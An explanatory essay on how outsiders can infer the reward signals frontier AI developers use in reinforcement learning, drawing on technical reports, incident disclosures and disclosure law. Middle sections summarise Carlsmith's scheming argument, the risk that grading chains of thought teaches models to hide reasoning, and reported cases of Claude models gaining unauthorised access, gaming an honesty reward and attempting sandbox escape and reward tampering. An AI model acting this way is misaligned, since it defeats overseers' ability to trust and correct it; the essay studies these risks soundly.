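# How outsiders can track which reward signals frontier AI models are trained on

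## Kinds of reward in frontier training and how evidence can tell them apart

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Developers then use later stages to make the model answer questions, complete tasks and refuse dangerous requests, which pretraining alone does not do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning.

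Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task, and the attempt, called an episode or rollout, receives a numerical score called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An episode can be a single answer to a maths question or hours of work in which the model edits files, runs commands and reads error messages. Longer episodes like this usually take place inside a training environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or task set with a grader.

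Most of these methods work by comparison. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a popular algorithm in which the model answers the same question anywhere from a few times to hundreds. The algorithm scores each try and shifts the model towards the better ones. If three of eight tries at an equation are right, the update favours those three. If all eight fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the comparison, which is a minor problem in school algebra but a serious one in long tasks.

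The mathematics is short. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write the general objective as choosing the weights that maximise the average, over tasks and attempts, of

r(y, x) − β · D

Here x is the task, y is the attempt and r is the reward. D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning began, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Some training recipes set β to zero and maximise reward alone. The formula is the same whether r comes from a proof checker, a second language model or a customer, so an outsider who knows a developer's algorithm still knows almost nothing about its rewards. Developers rarely publish the proportions in which they use different kinds of reward, and outsiders have to infer them.

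### Five reward sources

A reward source is whatever produces the score. Five kinds cover nearly everything that developers and researchers describe.

| Reward source | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic verifier | A program that checks an answer against a fixed criterion | A unit test runs the model's code and reports pass or fail |
| Model grader | A language model that scores an output, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria) | A grader gives a research summary a point for each required item |
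| Preference model | A model trained on people's choices between outputs, which then scores new ones | A scorer that has learned which of two chat replies raters tend to pick |
| User-behaviour signal | A reward computed from what real users do | A programmer keeps or deletes the model's edit |
| Real-world outcome signal | A reward computed from results outside the training system | Sales figures, or a measurement in a laboratory |

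Automatic verifiers suit tasks with a clear right answer. For other tasks, developers often use model graders, and one model can be trained on several reward sources. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that another language model graded against a rubric. They also report that Alibaba trained Qwen-3 across more than 20 domains using rule-based checks, graders with a reference answer and graders without one.

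A reward based on user behaviour needs no grader. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to one reinforcement-learning software library, describes a code-completion plugin that uses programmers' reactions to its suggestions as the reward. The plugin reports success if the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and failure if the programmer types something else or ten seconds pass without acceptance. Some commercial products work on the same principle. For example, the developer of the code editor Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses.

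### Closed verifiers and open-world signals

For tracking, the most important distinction between rewards is where they come from. A closed verifier, such as a unit test or a model grader, computes the reward entirely inside the developer's own system. An open-world signal is a reward that depends on people or events outside that system. A developer can run a closed verifier millions of times in private. Open-world signals are slower to collect and harder to conceal, because the developer has to wait for people to react or events to happen, and often needs a product that people are using.

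Some cases sit awkwardly across the line. A workable test is to ask who or what decides that the attempt succeeded.

If a developer trains a preference model on two years of users' ratings and then freezes it, the reward signal is closed. The ratings came from the outside world, but users' current reactions don't affect the score that a new attempt receives. If the developer instead retrains the preference model every week on ratings of the latest version's replies, the signal is open, because users' reactions to the current model affect its reward after a week's delay. If the delay shrinks and updated versions go back to users quickly, this becomes online reinforcement learning, which is training on the deployed model's own interactions with its users. Published accounts often don't give enough detail to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's report on its sycophancy problem, for example, lists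 thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal without making clear whether the ratings were fresh or whether they were used directly or through a preference model.

A task can have a closed reward even when its observations are open. Suppose a model searches the live web for a fact, and a program then compares its answer with a stored key. A website that goes offline may keep the model from earning the reward, but nothing on the web can change which answer counts as correct. An outsider who sees a developer's agents crawling real websites during training might therefore wrongly conclude that the developer has moved to open-world rewards.

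The hardest case to classify is an expert, such as a lawyer on contract to the developer, who scores a memo written for an invented client. The score is a closed signal, even though a person decides it, because the developer chose the lawyer, wrote the instructions and pays for the score, and no client or court ever acts on the memo. It fits best next to preference models, since both rest on a person's opinion of the output. If a real client used the memo and the reward depended on whether the deal went through, the signal would be open.

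Other writers classify rewards differently, and their categories do not match the distinction between closed and open-world rewards. Mittal and colleagues separate verifiable tasks, which have a definitive right answer, from non-verifiable ones such as creative writing, where the reward has to come from preference models, human feedback or language-model annotation. Most rewards for non-verifiable tasks are still closed. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, separate "grounded" rewards, which arise from the environment, from human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without waiting for its consequences. The contract lawyer is a clear case of prejudgement. But Silver and Sutton also count a proof checker and a materials simulator as sources of experience or grounded reward, and both are closed verifiers. A developer could therefore scale up training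 against a proof checker a hundredfold, moving far in the direction they describe, without using any open-world signal.

### The reward mix and its units

The reward mix is the share of training that each reward source supplies, and it depends on the unit used to measure training, such as episodes or tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on one million maths episodes of 10,000 tokens each, scored by an automatic verifier, and on 10,000 agent episodes of one million tokens each, scored by how real customers responded. Maths supplies 99 per cent of the episodes, but each source supplies ten billion tokens, or half the total. The developer could therefore truthfully say either that almost all of the training uses automatic verifiers or that half of it uses live customers.

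The example uses round numbers for the lengths, and its agent episodes are on the long side. *Cursor Composer 2.5*, a post by pueding on a programmers' site, puts current coding-agent episodes at more than 100,000 tokens. At exactly 100,000, the customers' share of the tokens in the example would fall from half to about 9 per cent.

Computing power, the third common unit, does not track either of the other two exactly. A model grader uses additional computing power for every attempt it reads. Episodes from live use require little extra, because the developer has already run the model to serve the customer and only has to add the scoring and the update. A developer that reported its mix by compute set aside for reinforcement learning could therefore understate live use considerably.

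Whether to count episodes or tokens depends on the question. Each episode usually ends in one score, so the number of episodes shows how often a reward source was used. The number of tokens better reflects how much behaviour those scores acted on. Several sources can also score the same attempt, which complicates the count in any unit. OpenAI describes a set of weighted reward signals that cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. A source may therefore contribute to every episode but have little influence on any of them.

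### Why the mix matters

Changing the relative weights of reward signals can change a model's character within one update. On April 24th, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It started to withdraw the update four days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode shows that a developer with full access to its own reward mix, and with favourable test results before release, could misjudge the effect of changing it.

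Mittal and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning merely makes a pretrained model more confident in answers it already favoured, in which case the choice of reward would matter less than the quality of the pretraining. They ran the same training procedure with two different rewards, one for correct answers to maths problems and one for answers that the original model considered likely. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, reached 66.9 per cent on a standard set of 500 problems when trained for correctness. When trained for likelihood, it peaked at around 63 per cent and then fell to 19.6 per cent by the end of the run. The gap at the peak is modest, and the test covered only small models and mathematics, but the advantage of the correctness reward was larger on harder problems.

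A third reason concerns safety. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an advanced model might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and care about something beyond the current episode. Carlsmith suggests that long episodes make such goals more likely. If a model's reward depends on what happens a month after it acts, training will improve its knowledge of distant consequences and its habits of reasoning about them, and the model could then develop a goal that extends past the month and draws on both. He describes part of the case as a hazy intuition. Overall, he estimates a roughly 25 per cent probability of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better-than-human model that developers train by standard methods on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks.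 He proposes shorter-horizon training as one remedy.

The main objection, which Carlsmith states himself, is that training exerts no direct pressure towards goals beyond the episode, because no reward can depend on events that come after it. A model that gives up reward during an episode for the sake of something later gets a lower score, so training pushes against the goal that made it do so, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. The exception is a model that already understands training well enough to earn the reward for strategic reasons, since it gives up no reward in the meantime. A commenter on the essay *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* makes a related point: covert power-seeking should appeal to a model only if it brings a benefit within the period that the reward covers, which is short in current training. That period may grow, however. Carlsmith notes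 that in a month-long episode, even a model that cares only about its reward in that episode would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward before the month ended.

The scheming argument depends on the reward's time horizon, which is separate from whether the reward is open or closed. A Tab key pressed within ten seconds is an open-world signal with a very short horizon, while a week-long programming project graded by unit tests at the end is closed and long. Carlsmith adds a troubling case. There isn't enough time to run many year-long episodes of trying to raise a company's profits, so a developer may instead reward short stretches of work according to an assessor's judgement of whether they will lead to profit in a year. The reward is closed and the episode is short, but if the method works as intended, it gives the model a goal that extends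 past the episode. Anyone who tracks reward sources because of scheming therefore needs to know both how long the episodes are and what the graders are asking for.

Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton, a Turing Award winner, predicted in 2025 that experience would become the main source of improvement and eventually far outweigh human data. They argued that high-quality human data was running out, and that a model trained on a rater's judgement cannot discover strategies the rater fails to appreciate. Their early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. They also give more open-ended examples, such as a health assistant with rewards based on heart rate and sleep, or a language tutor with rewards based on exam results. *Era of Experience*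 (2026), a post on a personal website, relays a report that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with about one billion dollars of initial funding.

The open part of the forecast will probably arrive slowly. One reason, which Silver and Sutton concede, is that learning from the physical world can go no faster than the world does. Another is that small error rates add up over long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about once in 87 attempts. With 40 steps, it succeeds about once in 7,500. A reward given only at the end will then nearly always be zero, and the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that took more than 12 million attempts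 to produce one success. It proposes rewarding intermediate points, which would mean more internal scoring. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (September 2026) disputes that the difficulty is inherent and attributes it to training choices, such as shortening tasks, making too few attempts per task and discarding hard cases. The question is unsettled, and the answer affects how soon developers could train on distant results in the world.

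Developers do want open signals, however. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, explains that simulating a computer is fairly easy but simulating a user is not. A developer that wants its model to work well with people therefore has an ongoing reason to learn from real people.

### How much an observation proves

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer has moved towards open-world signals will mostly see things that fit either answer. The standard tool for weighing them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Bayes' rule, written in odds, says that

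odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. An outsider starts by giving a 20 per cent chance to the hypothesis that a developer draws more than a tenth of its reinforcement-learning episodes from live use. The outsider then learns that the developer's privacy policy allows training on customers' conversations. Perhaps 90 per cent of developers who draw that much from live use would have such a policy, but so would 60 per cent of those who don't, since the permission is useful for many other purposes. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

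In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such developers, 200 train heavily on live use, and 180 of those have the policy. Of the other 800, 480 have it. Seeing the policy therefore raises the probability that a developer trains heavily on live use from 20 per cent to 27 per cent (180 of the 660 with the policy).

Suppose instead we had observed that the developer replaces its model with a newly trained version several times a day. Perhaps only 30 per cent of heavy users of live data do this, and 1 per cent of the rest. Then 60 of the 200 heavy users show the sign and 8 of the 800 others, so the likelihood ratio is 30 and the probability that the developer is a heavy user rises to 88 per cent. This sign is far better evidence than the policy, even though most heavy users don't show it, because it is so rare among the others.

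The policy is weaker evidence than daily updates when present, but stronger evidence when absent. A missing policy would leave 20 developers against 320, lowering the probability from 20 per cent to 6 per cent. Missing daily updates would leave 140 against 792, lowering it only to 15 per cent. An outsider therefore learns little from failing to find a rare sign.

The strong result also depends on how often the sign turns up by accident, which outsiders know poorly. If 5 per cent of the other developers updated their models that often for ordinary engineering reasons, the 88 per cent would drop to 60. Most of the work on an indicator therefore goes into finding out what else could produce it. Several indicators can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only after allowing for how they depend on each other.

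The likelihood ratio leaves out some practical matters, such as delay. A technical report describes completed training, so an outsider who relies on it learns about an earlier mix of rewards. A contract for new training environments may come before the training it pays for. Indicators with different delays can therefore disagree for months during a change, even if all of them are accurate.

Another consideration is how easily a developer could produce the evidence without doing the training it suggests, or hide training it did do. A developer can easily publish a sentence about learning from users, but frequent retraining on live data is hard to stage. Selective disclosure is even easier than making a false statement. Patel and AJ give the example of the Qwen team, which disclosed that one stage of reinforcement learning had used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, suggesting great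 efficiency, but gave no figure for the next stage, which Patel and AJ believe was much larger.

Some indicators show how much reinforcement learning a developer does but not where the reward comes from. If a developer triples the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning, the increase may have gone to mathematics with an answer key or to episodes from live customers. If the increase is equally likely under both hypotheses, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the 20 per cent probability unchanged. The amount is still useful to know, because the more of a model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the more its behaviour will depend on the reward mix.

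## What developers publish about their reward signals

The easiest evidence to get about a reward mix is what the developer publishes. Technical reports for open-weight models, which anyone may download, are the most detailed, and the best of them explain how each kind of task is scored. Cursor's report on its coding model is nearly as detailed. Developers' accounts of their own training mistakes cover less ground but sometimes include a percentage. System cards, the safety documents that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic release with a new model, contain little about rewards, and the disclosures that regulators require contain even less.

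### Technical reports for open-weight models

StepFun, a Chinese developer, describes its reward system in unusual detail in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on the model of the same name. It separates tasks with verifiable rewards from tasks without them, and uses additional reward methods for agents that search the web or write research reports.

| Task | What produces the reward |
|---|---|
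| Logic puzzles, instruction following | A rule-based program |
| Code | Test cases run in a sandbox, with a soft score |
| Maths and science | A language model that compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Open-ended requests | A reward model that compares the answer with a fixed rival answer |
| Web search | A language model that scores how well the entities in the answer match |
| Research reports | A language model that applies a rubric |

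For maths and science, StepFun uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the grader. StepFun instructs it to reject incomplete answers, compare the final answer with the reference, allow for rounding, and then check each step of the reasoning. A correct answer with faulty working fails. In a test of 450 training steps on an internal model, training with this grader gave results 2.0 per cent better on average than training with a standard answer-matching program.

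StepFun classifies these rewards as "verifiable", but a language model assigns the scores. An outsider who assumed that fixed programs scored every verifiable task would overestimate how much of the training relies on such programs.

Open-ended requests go through a longer process. StepFun starts with a copy of its own model and trains it by reinforcement learning on pairs of responses, rewarding it for picking the one that the preference data favours. A second model, MetaRM, reduces that reward when the first picks the right response for a bad reason. The finished reward model then compares each new response with a fixed reference response and gives its confidence that the new one is better. StepFun lowers this confidence for long answers and converts it into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry formula, which assigns each competitor a strength:

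P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. Equal strengths give a win rate of 50 per cent, and a one-unit lead gives 73 per cent. Responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive zero. In a 200-step test, MetaRM improved results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark.

For research reports, the grader marks each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or failed. StepFun found that "partly satisfied" verdicts often disagreed with experts' preferences, so it converts the three verdicts into a two-valued reward. All of these rewards are closed. StepFun takes some of its post-training prompts from records of people using its models, but users' reactions don't affect the score in the reward system it describes.

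The report gives almost enough information to calculate the reward mix. Each round of generation produces 4,096 attempts at reasoning prompts (256 prompts with 16 attempts each), 4,096 at preference prompts (512 with 8 each) or 1,024 at tool-use prompts (128 with 8 each). If the three kinds of round were equally common, tool use would supply 11 per cent of the attempts. If tool-use rounds were four times as common as each of the others, it would supply a third. StepFun draws each batch from the different domains according to "predefined sampling probabilities", which it must have set to run the training but does not publish.

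Even if developers published the share of training episodes that used each reward signal, outsiders would not know each signal's share of the compute, because some episodes use far more compute than others. In an early version of StepFun's search training, about 5 per cent of episodes took up roughly 80 per cent of the compute used to generate all the episodes.

StepFun does publish a data mix for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example answers. General requests make up 36 per cent of the examples but only 11 per cent of the tokens. Nothing links these shares to the reinforcement-learning mix, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate it.

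Another complication is that StepFun first uses reinforcement learning to train expert models for separate domains. It then trains a single new model to imitate the experts' answers, and puts that model through further reinforcement learning. The rewards used to train the experts therefore affect the released model indirectly, and a reward mix calculated only from the final model's episodes would omit them.

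NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models show how a developer's account of its reward signals can change within months. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes separate stages of reinforcement learning. The main stage covers many environments with verifiable rewards. Software engineering has its own stage after that, because those attempts are slower and need longer contexts, and would hold up the shorter tasks. The final stage uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a preference model provides the score, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction.

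By June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) was describing a unified stage that covered all of NVIDIA's environments, from terminal use and office work to maths, safety and chat. NVIDIA calls the whole stage reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, but the list also includes "general model usability", and it is hard to see how a fixed program could check that. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described verifiable rewards and RLHF running together, with each attempt going to the verifier or reward model for its environment. This probably makes the mix of reward signals harder to infer. If the stages were separate, an outsider who learned the length of each could estimate how much training used preference models. In a joint run, the split depends on how the developer weights the environments, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* refers readers to an earlier NVIDIA publication for the weighting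 method.

Developers sometimes document individual environments quite precisely. In the October report, a competitive-programming environment compiles the model's C++ program, runs it against tests and gives 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Another has the model search company filings, collect evidence and submit an answer with sources. The filings come from the outside world, but the reward is closed, as in the earlier case of a model searching the live web.

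Published batch sizes can be ambiguous. The June and October reports both give a global batch size of 8,192 with 16 attempts per sample. Each update uses 131,072 attempts if the batch counts tasks, but only 8,192 attempts, on 512 tasks, if it counts attempts, so a reader could misjudge the scale of an update by a factor of 16. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which covers a smaller model for local use, counts attempts, describing 32 prompts with 16 attempts each as "a batch size of 512".

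Secondary sources sometimes give total counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to the field, reports that Nemotron 3 Super used 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million attempts. These totals are useful for judging the scale of training, but they don't show how the attempts were divided among the environments.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found rubric-like criteria in reports on several production models, including open-weight ones. DeepSeek-V4 uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 has criteria for chat and role-playing, such as creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey concludes that developers often document these practices only partially. Open-weight reports are therefore good evidence that a reward source exists, but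 weak evidence of how much a developer uses it.

### Cursor's simulated coding sessions

Cursor sells a product that its model works inside, so its report is a useful comparison. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor tried to make this training resemble real use as closely as possible. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine with a full development environment. The model uses tools like those in the product, and a shadow copy of Cursor's backend handles functions such as semantic search.

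The main reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and whether it follows software engineering principles. Tests can check correctness, but the other two criteria probably need a model grader, at least in part. The researchers do not specify one. They also add rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

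The researchers also watched for unwanted habits during training and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began writing long reasoning in code comments, and at another it fell back on using only the terminal. Any single figure for Composer 2's reward mix would therefore average over a changing set of rewards.

Cursor publishes the formula for its penalty on effort, which discourages the model from working too long on easy requests:

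C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the model's effort, including thinking tokens, tool calls and the number of turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as x rises. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, a unit adds 1 at the start and 0.1 after 99 units. Unnecessary effort on a small fix therefore adds much more to the penalty than a few more steps in a long task. The text does not give the weights that go into x, so readers can't work out how much the penalty counted relative to correctness.

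A chart in Cursor's report on Composer divides the training tasks by category of coding work, which is more detail than StepFun gives for its reinforcement learning. But one category could draw on several rewards, and the report doesn't break the tasks down by reward source. The reinforcement learning it describes uses simulated sessions with closed rewards. Cursor has separately described training Composer on users' responses in real time, but someone who read only this report would probably conclude that Composer learns nothing from its users.

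### Disclosures after mistakes

Some of the most specific figures about closed models come from developers' reports of accidentally rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, and they try not to reward or penalise it because a model might then learn to hide its reasoning. If they choose to report such a mistake, they have to explain which scores were involved and how many of the model's attempts those scores affected.

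In 2026, OpenAI published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It had shared an early draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the model graders in OpenAI's training had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of training attempts.

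At least 1.5 per cent of the attempts in question had a model grader, and any attempts whose graders could not see the reasoning would add to that share. Redwood Research could not tell whether the percentage referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only the portion in which the mistake occurred.

OpenAI argued that the mistake probably did little harm. It found that the visible reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no change in this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

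Redwood Research mostly agreed, but described a case that this evidence could miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those, the model could learn over a long run to stop mentioning it while every broad measure stayed the same. Such attempts would be 15 in a million of the total. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Whether they matter depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case these attempts would account for about 150 million.

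OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately graded chains of thought, and all but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought that rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently. Overall, it estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. It added that the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

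OpenAI edited its post to answer Redwood's most important questions. This is a rare case of an outside reviewer getting a closed developer to publish more about its training rewards.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported exposing about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 8 per cent is not comparable with OpenAI's 1.5 per cent, which is the share of attempts that a particular model grader scored. Anthropic's figure is the share in which the reward function could see the reasoning, and a reward function may be an ordinary program. Anthropic may therefore have used model graders on less than 8 per cent of attempts.

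Anthropic published a broader account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on 31 August 2026. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its review system could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

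This freeze was separate from a pause in the summer, when Anthropic stopped using higher-risk training environments on pre-release models for several weeks. That pause followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some of the higher-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor.

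The 10 per cent is a share of environments, and a developer may use some environments far more often than others. If Anthropic had 1,000 environments and flagged 100, those 100 could have supplied 1 per cent of the episodes or half of them. The post does not break down the flagged environments into those with automatic verifiers and those with model graders.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started adding disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had not mentioned one, a habit it had picked up from environments whose prompts did. Outsiders learned about the honesty reward and the reviewer prompts through this failure.

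To study the effects of flawed environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not behave this way to the same degree. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it does not show what would happen if they made up 10 per cent of a production mix. It is still a good reason to want to know the quality of a developer's rewards as well as their sources.

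### System cards and transparency scores

Closed developers write system cards mainly to report safety tests, and the cards usually describe training in general terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers among the training sources. None of this identifies a reward signal. The material from users, for example, could be conversations for the model to imitate, tasks for it to practise or ratings that determine its score.

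System cards sometimes contain useful details, again because of a mistake. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported an earlier error that had exposed chains of thought to a training signal in a much smaller number of episodes, most of them near the end of training. But system cards do not normally list the graders, the number of environments, or the size of the reinforcement-learning run.

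Published scores suggest that this reticence is common. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, rates major developers on what they disclose. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found companies least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Details of data and computing power would help an outsider estimate how much reinforcement learning a developer does and on what, and usage figures would show how much live use there is to learn from. Even a developer with a high score may not have published its reward mix, since it can describe its datasets thoroughly without saying how it scored the model's attempts.

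### What the law requires

No disclosure rule in the European Union or California requires developers to state their mix of reward signals. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Providers use it to describe public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, synthetic data and user data.

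As with the privacy policy in the earlier example, a "yes" to the question about user data is weak evidence that a developer trains on live use, while a "no" is stronger evidence that it doesn't. Even a "no" is open to interpretation, since a pressed Tab key or a deleted edit may not count as content used for training when the model never reads it.

The Act also requires technical documentation. An annex to the Act lists what this must cover, including the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The last item could cover reward signals. The Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, covers similar information. Developers provide this documentation to regulators on request and do not have to publish it. A developer could probably meet the requirement on optimisation with a few sentences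 about helpfulness and accuracy, without giving percentages.

In the United States, the nearest equivalents are two Californian laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013, on training-data transparency, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including their sources and whether they contain personal information or synthetic data. SB 53, which applies to developers of frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and calls for a report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses. A developer could comply fully with both laws without disclosing what produced the reward in reinforcement learning.

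### What a document's silence proves

A developer's silence about a reward source is evidence that it didn't use that source only to the extent that it would have mentioned using it. The earlier illustration assumed a 20 per cent chance that a developer trains heavily on live use. Suppose 70 per cent of developers that do so would mention it in a detailed technical report, but only 5 per cent would mention it in a system card. These numbers are invented, and they assume that no developer would falsely claim to train on live use. Silence in the technical report would then lower the probability from 20 per cent to 7, while silence in the system card would lower it only to 19.

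Cursor's example suggests that 70 per cent may be too high even for a detailed report. If the true figure were 40 per cent, a report that didn't mention training on users would lower the probability only to 13 per cent. A developer may leave it out without hiding anything, because a technical report describes how a team built one version of a model, and training on users may begin after release or belong to a different team.

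Every developer that trains on several reward sources in one run has to choose how often each appears, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about the shares from a developer's failure to publish them. StepFun describes only closed rewards and omits its sampling probabilities, and a developer with a large open-world share could omit its own for the same commercial reasons.

The absence of an incident report is even weaker evidence about how a developer trained its models. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought only after it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on earlier training. A developer without such a system could have made the same mistake for years without knowing it had anything to disclose. Outsiders therefore have detailed figures for some of the developers that looked for errors and chose to publish them, and those developers may not have made the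 most errors.

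## Signs that a model is trained on live use

Training on live use can leave traces outside a developer's documents. For example, the model behind a product may change every few hours, or the company may tell customers that its product learns from them. But several other practices leave similar traces, and most don't involve a reward from users.

### Four practices that look alike

Online reinforcement learning, as defined earlier, rewards the current model for users' responses to it. Updated versions usually reach users within hours or days.

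A developer can also store user conversations and use them months later to train its next model. It might train the model to imitate the best answers, or give it users' requests as practice tasks and have a model grader score its attempts. Users' reactions don't determine a reward in either case.

A third practice is to train a preference model on users' ratings. The resulting reward is open only if the developer keeps retraining the preference model on ratings of the current model's replies.

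Memory features involve no training. The application saves notes or past chats and inserts the relevant parts into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens. A model can therefore seem to learn a lot about a person while its weights stay the same.

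| Practice | Do the weights change? | What decides the score | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes, every few hours or days | Users' responses to the current model | Small, frequent changes for all users, often under the same product name |
| Retraining on stored conversations | Yes, at each release | Often a model grader; there is no score if the model only imitates | Terms that allow training on chats, long storage periods, changes that arrive with named releases |
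| Preference model built from user ratings | Yes, when the developer trains against it | The preference model | Rating buttons, requests to choose between two replies |
| Memory | No | Nothing | An immediate change for one user, which goes away if that user deletes the memory |

An outsider can identify memory by correcting the model on some point in one account, then asking about that point both there and in a new account. If the model is using memory, the first account will reflect the correction at once and the second never will. Online reinforcement learning would probably cause no visible change in either account, because a single correction has almost no influence on an update computed from many users' data. The test can't distinguish the other three practices from one another, since they all change weights that every user shares.

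The boundaries between these practices are also blurry. A talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, describes a spectrum from developers that train once on a batch of past interactions, to those that train daily, to those that update the model after each request.

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, is in the middle of this spectrum. Its assistant answers merchants' questions about their shops by writing database queries. Every day, Shopify collects real conversations that a model grader scored poorly. Several frontier models criticise each failure, another step merges their criticisms into a hint, and the assistant tries the conversation again with the hint. The new attempt becomes training material if the grader approves it. Human annotators correct the conversations that still fail. Shopify then fine-tunes a smaller model on the corrected conversations and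 trains it further with reinforcement learning, using the grader to provide the reward.

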